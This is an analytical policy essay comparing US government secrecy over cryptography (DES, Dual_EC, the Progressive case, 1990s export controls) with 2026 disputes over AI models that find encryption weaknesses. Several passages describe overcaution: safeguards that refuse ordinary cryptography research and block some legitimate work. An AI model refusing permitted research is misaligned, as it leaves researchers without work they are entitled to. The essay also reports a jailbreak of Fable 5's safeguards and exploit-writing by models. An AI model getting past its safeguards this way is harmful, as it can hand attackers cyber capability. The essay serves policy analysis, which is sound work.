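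The DES tables and the Dual_EC points must have looked very similar to an outsider, because both were numbers in a published standard that nobody would explain, and the NSA had asked people to keep quiet about how they were chosen. The secrecy protected a strength in DES and probably a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers could study both standards in full and still not know which was which until someone rediscovered the secret attack or leaked the documents.

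In a third case, it is still not known whether the NSA planted a weakness. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends 15 elliptic curves, and the NSA chose the starting numbers, or seeds, that produced them. The procedure for turning a seed into a curve is public and its results are unpredictable, so the agency could not directly pick the curve it wanted. But Felten explains that if the agency knew that one curve in a million had a secret weakness, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, found that how hard this kind of sabotage is depends on what proof the public demands that a curve has not been rigged.

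NIST should have asked whether Dual_EC could hide a trapdoor. A standards body can refuse any design that might hide one without having to guess at anyone's motives. That rule would have worked well for Dual_EC, which was slow and had three approved alternatives. NIST could also have kept the generator and chosen new points at random in public. But the same rule would have counted against the DES tables, and the bureau might have ended up with tables that outsiders trusted but foreign codebreakers could beat. The rule does little harm when there are good alternatives or when values can be chosen at random in public, but it does a lot when the agency knows something important that nobody else does.

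### A test that nobody can inspect

Cryptographers eventually understood DES and Dual_EC because they could study the full algorithms. Outsiders can't study the NSA's AI hacking benchmark in the same way because it is classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* lists this as a failing.

A bad benchmark would do less direct harm than a bad encryption standard, since it would not put a back door into anyone's product. The danger is in what the agency chooses to measure. Suppose the NSA breaks into foreign networks with a technique that nobody else knows. If it tests for the technique and Heron does well, Heron may get the label, and Alder Labs will not be able to find out why. If it leaves the technique out to keep it secret, Heron may avoid the label even though it could use the technique against American hospitals. Either way, Alder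 can't tell a sound result from a mistake or an attempt to protect a spying method.

Advice would be even harder to judge. After the test, officials might ask Alder to train Heron not to look for flaws in a certain make of router. They might want to protect thousands of companies that have not yet installed a fix, or to preserve the NSA's own access to those routers. Alder might well agree in either case, as IBM did when the NSA asked it to keep quiet about the tables.

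Once Heron is on sale, civilian testers can measure its hacking ability, an advantage that outsiders lacked with DES. If they found it far better at hacking than a model that the NSA had labelled, the agency would need to explain its labelling. But this check only works if people know which models have the label.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI tests than it was for encryption. A good encryption algorithm stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. But developers could train their models on a published hacking test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. Alder would then know when to expect a review,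 but not whether its result was right.

Officials could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each set of tasks before using it, as Anthropic did with its evidence of unrepaired flaws, and release the tasks when they retire them. Outsiders could then check that the tasks had been reasonable and that nobody had changed them after seeing a model's results. They might wait a year or two, instead of the 17 years it took to get an explanation of the DES tables. The NSA would probably still refuse to release tasks based on techniques it was using, and those are the ones where its two missions are most likely to conflict.

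## Restricting research: nuclear secrets, academic cryptography and AI codebreaking

IBM's researchers kept differential cryptanalysis secret, although no law required them to. For most private research, the American government can only request secrecy. Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders and covers information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, and that an official has decided should be secret. A mathematician who makes a discovery without government money can normally publish it, even if the NSA objects. Congress has made two important exceptions, for nuclear weapons and for patents.

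### Laws that reach private knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it. On its face, the definition includes a private citizen's own calculations as well as the files of a weapons laboratory. Anyone who passes on restricted data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country commits a crime. The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance.

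Inventors who want a patent normally have to let the government publish how their invention works, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it keep some inventions secret. The Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, including the NSA. If an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can keep renewing it. An inventor who breaks it risks up to two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, though it is hard to prove what a secret invention would have earned.

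Just over 6,000 of these orders were in force at the end of September 2022, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover government-funded inventions. Officials call the orders on purely private inventions "John Doe" orders.

Suppose Heron, Alder Labs' invented model, finds a weakness in a widely used encryption method. The rules would affect Alder very differently:

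| Rule | When secrecy begins | Would it bind Alder? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | When an official classifies the information | Only if Alder did the work for the government or under its control |
| Atomic Energy Act | When the information first exists | No, because the finding is not about nuclear weapons or material |
| Invention Secrecy Act | When the Patent Office issues an order | Only if Alder applied for a patent |

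Alder could easily avoid all three. The NSA would then have to rely on persuasion and on export rules, which officials have also tried to apply to published code.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the born-secret doctrine came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked this out from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stopping citizens from debating nuclear policy. The magazine asked the Energy Department to check the material for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March the government went to court.

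The government wanted a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government's lawyers argued that this case was different because Congress had expressly authorized an injunction by law, and because the article could help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. They said it made no difference that Morland had used public sources, since someone who combines scattered facts can produce a secret that none of them reveals alone.

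The magazine's lawyers answered that the government could not make public information secret again, and that the Act was too vague to justify censorship. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, gave evidence for the government. Physicists from Argonne, a government laboratory, gave evidence for the magazine. They thought that a competent colleague could have worked out the same ideas from open literature.

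Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon would take enormous industrial resources. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, while a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March he banned publication of the disputed parts while the case continued.

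Much of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers got clearances to read it but could not discuss it with their clients. That spring, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with closely related information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and the government said it had declassified them by mistake.

The ban failed because other people could do what Morland had done. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, included much of the same information in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. An appeals court had heard arguments but never ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution lets the government apply the doctrine to private work.

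The government had delayed the article by just under six months. By suing, it had also revealed that Morland was roughly right, which no reader could have been sure of from the article alone.

### The NSA against the professors

Cryptography has never had an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, and the NSA noticed this in the late 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had shown how two people who have never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. Academics were now producing work that the agency had thought only it would do.

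In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that it might break arms export rules by publishing papers on cryptography and discussing them at international meetings. He gave only a home address, but reporters for the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written as a private citizen.

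The letter came from one man with no official standing, but whoever was behind it, it led Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to consult lawyers. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig were due to present papers at a conference at Cornell University that October. On the advice of a Stanford lawyer, Hellman read the papers himself while the students stood beside him in silence. MIT delayed mailing copies of the paper describing RSA, the method that later beat the NSA's own design for digital signatures, until December, while its lawyers studied the rules. No one was prosecuted.

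The following April the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two encryption inventions. One was by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed in Seattle. Both men went to the press, and Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested on his behalf. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic mistake.

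Inman had decided that the agency could no longer refuse to talk about its work. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that "unrestrained public discussion" of cryptology would damage the government's ability to read foreign communications and to protect its own. A published method might prompt a foreign government to replace a code that the NSA was reading, or help an enemy attack an American one. He asked academics for restraint and raised the possibility of a law that would control a small core of cryptographic research, much as the Atomic Energy Act controls weapons data. The difficulty for academics was that Inman could not tell them which ideas belonged to that core without revealing secrets.

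The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Baum was one of its two chairmen, and Davida and Hellman were both members, as was the NSA's general counsel. The group considered a law that would let the agency stop publication, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead:

- The NSA would tell researchers which subjects worried it, and they could send it manuscripts on those subjects before publication.
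- The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list drawn up by the head of the National Academy of Sciences.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

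Davida, the only dissenter, argued in a minority report that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that ordinary people and businesses needed good cryptography to protect the growing amount of data on computers. He also feared that scientists who got used to asking permission would avoid the subjects most likely to cause trouble. This fear was reasonable after what had happened at Stanford and MIT, where people had changed their plans without being ordered to.

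Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA during the 1980s. The agency seems to have asked for few changes, and the practice gradually faded as the field grew. One of its failures involved Merkle, the former student who had stood silent at Cornell. By 1989 he was at Xerox and had designed some new ciphers. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But a copy reached John Gilmore, a computer entrepreneur who later co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and he posted it on the internet.

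Patent secrecy also failed to hold back ideas that had already spread. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an Israeli team's method for proving identity without revealing a password or key. Adi Shamir and his colleagues had already presented the work in public, and the government soon withdrew the order. Their method built on zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser had helped to invent a few years earlier.

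### What the AI companies confirmed

In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing new codebreaking research. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks didn't threaten any system in use, so the company had little reason to withhold them.

It treated another set of findings very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses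 to the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Officials had acknowledged the discoveries three days earlier, but their statements differed. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Clearer guidance would still have helped a hospital decide how much to spend on new encryption this year.

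The joint statement neither mentioned a request to pause research nor announced a pause. The companies wrote that they test their models' codebreaking ability before release.

### What unnamed sources reported

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of it, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

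Three days later, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google had paused too, and that its cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relays that the NSA was also considering lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at any significant codebreaking result. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

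The accounts agree that the NSA asked for a pause but differ on how far the companies complied. VandeHei, who dates the private talks to the summer, thought it was unclear whether all the companies had stopped. Anthropic published four papers on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, well after its work had supposedly been paused, though it may have finished the research earlier or the request may not have covered it. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for stopping. Faisal cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November not to use the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

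OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming this on the record. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called the handling of such research "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make", but did not describe what the government had decided.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This was not quite a denial, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology down. The NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

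Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) went further than other reports by calling the request a directive. It also noted that the NSA's legal authority was unclear, though a request needs none. The small team might change the legal position. If Alder's researchers began working on Heron's discovery for the NSA, officials could argue that the government now had the right to classify the results. One of Reuters' sources had a similar worry, that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it.

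On the day of the NSA's reply, Anthropic barred customers from using its Claude models to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* reported. The company had promised tighter safeguards in the joint statement. There is no public evidence that the NSA required this rule, though it closely resembles one of the restrictions that Reuters described.

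### The case for delay

A company can often fix a software flaw in days with an update. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to fix, because every product that uses the method has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption to take several years. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and a small hospital or water company will probably take longer. If the companies published their methods before then, they would help attackers while most defenders could not respond.

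Secrecy also harms defenders less here than it usually would, because the remedy is already public. A bank can adopt NIST's new standards without knowing how an attack works. It only has to believe that the danger is real, and a joint warning from the government and the companies that made the discoveries should persuade most banks.

These are reasons to withhold results, whereas the argument for stopping the research itself is mainly about theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If Alder never develops Heron's discovery into a practical attack, a spy inside Alder cannot steal it. The argument is stronger for those who have less trust in the AI companies' security.

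### The case for openness

Critics of the pause doubt that it can keep the knowledge from foreign competitors. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

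If that figure is right, secrecy would be worth very little. If an American model found a weakness in early October, a Chinese model could find it in early January, months before even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption. This estimate is crude because a lab that is 90 days behind in general might be much further behind in codebreaking, or might not devote enough computing power to the right problem, although rivals now know that there is something to find.

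Hansen got round the ban on the hydrogen bomb article within six months, but IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about 16 years. Few outsiders were working on the subject then, whereas in 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months. The long secrecy over DES is therefore a poor guide to how long similar secrecy could last now.

Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She accepted that people who find a danger to systems in use should disclose it carefully, but she objected to slowing down discovery itself. She argued that encryption methods earn trust by surviving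 attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, which suggests they had some reservations about a pause.

Her distinction matters most for the new standards. The government is telling everyone to move to post-quantum encryption as fast as possible, and it would be much better to learn of any serious weakness in those methods before the whole world adopts them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, for roughly this reason. Anthropic's new rules nevertheless cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements as well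 as on the methods now in use.

Outsiders have caught mistakes of this kind before. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the NSA-designed Clipper chip. If only cleared researchers had been allowed to look for weaknesses, Blaze would have needed the government's approval to do that work.

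In an essay titled *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) wrote that AI models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research that the same models would have assisted a few weeks earlier. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory, but estimates that they will affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus model. Because cryptographers are a tiny share of users, the safeguards could still block much of their work. Grubbs expects that big companies will negotiate exceptions and that small firms and universities will not.

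The theft argument still holds despite much of this criticism, because a lab can protect work in a small, closely guarded team better than work spread across the company. A secure team could keep testing the new standards without publishing attacks on the old ones. If that is what the NSA asked for, the request was more reasonable than a general halt to research. But someone has to decide who joins the team, how long it may keep a result secret, and what happens when its members and the agency disagree. The 1981 scheme had written rules on some of these points, including an appeals committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. Any professor could also ignore the scheme and publish anyway. A cryptographer who relies on a commercial model in 2026 has no such choice if its owner agrees to the agency's terms.

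## Export controls: encryption in the 1990s, AI models in 2026

The arms export rules that Joseph Meyer cited in his 1977 letter restricted encryption far more than the NSA's requests for restraint did, because breaking the rules was a crime. In June 2026 the government used related export rules for civilian technology to take two AI models off the market.

Export controls can stop a release inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

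Suppose the Commerce Department requires a licence to export Heron, a hypothetical model made by Alder Labs, to any country. Without a licence, Alder can no longer sell Heron to a bank in Toronto. If using the model counts as receiving its technology, Alder also can't serve a Canadian student in Ohio or let a French engineer on a work visa run Heron in Alder's own office. Alder may still serve Americans, but it has to know which customers are American. If it sells to anyone with an email address and a credit card, it doesn't know this and may have to switch Heron off for everybody.

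### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the US government kept most encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA to judge how strong a product's encryption was and whether it should go abroad. The agency was advising on which foreigners could buy products that would make its spying harder. Companies complained that they could not find out its criteria.

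In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on quick export approval for mass-market products that used either of two ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Banks could often get permission to export DES, which used 56-bit keys, but 40 bits became the practical limit for ordinary software. The last column below assumes a machine that tries 89 billion keys a second, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES-cracking machine did in 1998.

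| Key length | Possible keys | Compared with 40 bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 65,536 times as many | 9.4 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 times as many | 120 billion billion years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. The export version still created 128-bit keys, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a test message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

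The export limit on encryption weakened security in the United States too. Netscape had to keep foreigners from downloading the stronger browser, which made it harder for Americans to get, so many Americans used the export version.

### A program, a book and a lawsuit

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email with keys far too long to guess. Copies soon appeared on the internet and in other countries. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him or giving a reason.

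The rules treated printed code differently from the same code on a computer. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but it classed a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, which foreign readers could scan or type in.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, who later helped to show how the back door in Dual_EC could work, was a graduate student at Berkeley. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. A hash function reduces a message to a short fingerprint, and the government did not control exports of ordinary ones. Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle and discuss it with other mathematicians, so that year he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it told him that he did. Posting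 the code online would have made it available to foreigners, and under the arms rules even explaining controlled technical data to a foreign student in California could count as an export.

Bernstein sued in 1995, represented by lawyers working with the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that the process could go on indefinitely, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

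The Bernstein case is a weaker precedent than EFF suggests when it now credits the litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech". The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government rewrote its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not strike the rules down.

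### From 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The NSA still had a say through the Defense Department, which reviewed licence requests, and the Justice Department became a reviewer too. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover users' keys. The Clipper chip had relied on much the same idea, and customers disliked both.

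In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country, after a single technical review. People who published source code for free mostly had only to notify the government, which passed the notices to the NSA. The government had been losing in the lower courts, though no final judgment had forced the change. Congress was also considering bills to loosen the rules, and foreign companies were already selling strong encryption.

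### The attacks of 2015

The old limits caused trouble for another 15 years. When a browser connects to a website, they first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s websites needed to support weak "export-grade" methods so that foreign browsers could connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these methods, but many websites never turned them off.

In March 2015 researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker intercepts the connection between the browser and the website and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit public key. (Public keys work differently from the keys in the table above, so their lengths are not comparable.) Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not requested one. An attacker could then break it in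 about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power, and could often reuse the result because many websites kept the same key for a long time.

About a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's public site, were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack. In May a related attack, Logjam, worked on about 7 percent of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparation, the attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

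Website operators and browser makers were partly to blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old code. But the code was there because of the export rules, and it endangered Americans as well as the foreigners whose messages the NSA had wanted to read. A ban on an AI model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to undo, because the developer can restore the model for everyone at once.

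### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute escalated because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They suggested that he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent that day.

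Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

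The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not mention the jailbreak in any detail. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

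Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

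David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in the government's defense that the jailbreak could make "a cyber weapon" usable, and that officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the two sides disagreed about a basic fact, how well the safeguards worked.

Amazon reported that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But it does not rule out that a similar jailbreak could have unlocked something worse,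 and officials had only a day or so to find out.

### Getting the models back

Talks went on for over two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained blocked. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

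On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with official testers, and set aside computing power for government research. In his letter, Lutnick linked the decision to promises from the company, according to DW.

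Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised that anyone in any country could run it. Z.ai must have built the model before the shutdown, though it may well have changed its marketing in response. They also argue that such a ban denies most engineers at the leading developers access to their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover.

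Their broader comparison with encryption is reasonable, because in both cases foreign customers could turn to suppliers that the American rules did not cover. But the 40-bit limit lasted for years and made the exported product permanently worse, whereas Fable 5 was available again in under three weeks.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was due to release its GPT-5.6 models in the same month. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

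OpenAI complied on 26 June, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the restriction "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light", according to Axios, quoted by the Center for American Progress. The general launch followed a day later, ending a restriction that had lasted 13 days.

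Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but he now objected to restricting access to the best American models. Trump had earlier promised to favour innovation, and Sacks wrote in a post, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

### Does export law cover access to a model?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

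Whether the law allowed this one depends largely on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model. These fit the legal definition of technology best. But customers who use a model through its developer's servers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees.
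- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and this could include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But most answers have nothing to do with attacks, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two.
- **Any use of the model.** This is what the directive restricted, and the legal basis for it is the weakest.

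The third theory conflicts with the government's past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

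Harvard Law Review also draws on how the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software. The rule covers source code but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government might argue that a chatbot's answers are deemed exports because foreign developers can copy the model by distillation, training their own model on those answers. But since the rule excludes object code despite a similar risk, the possibility of distillation is unlikely to make a chatbot's answers a deemed export.

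The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, although the letter itself covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown thought the models' capabilities provided a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

The other authority the letter cited lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that authority's consultation and public notice procedure. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

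On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the lawsuit. It did so without having to show that the law allowed the controls, and the Commerce Department could try the same legal theory again.

The Bernstein case is only a partial guide to how a court would rule. Bernstein wanted to publish his code, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells a service. A ban on publishing an open-weight model would be much closer to what the judges considered in 1999. The judges' complaints about procedure apply more directly to Anthropic, because Lutnick's June letter set no standard for lifting the ban and no deadline for a decision, and he reserved broad discretion over the list of approved users. The lawsuit also claimed that the model and its answers were protected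 "informational materials", an argument that opponents of the encryption rules had made in court in the 1990s.

### Is the review a licence in practice?

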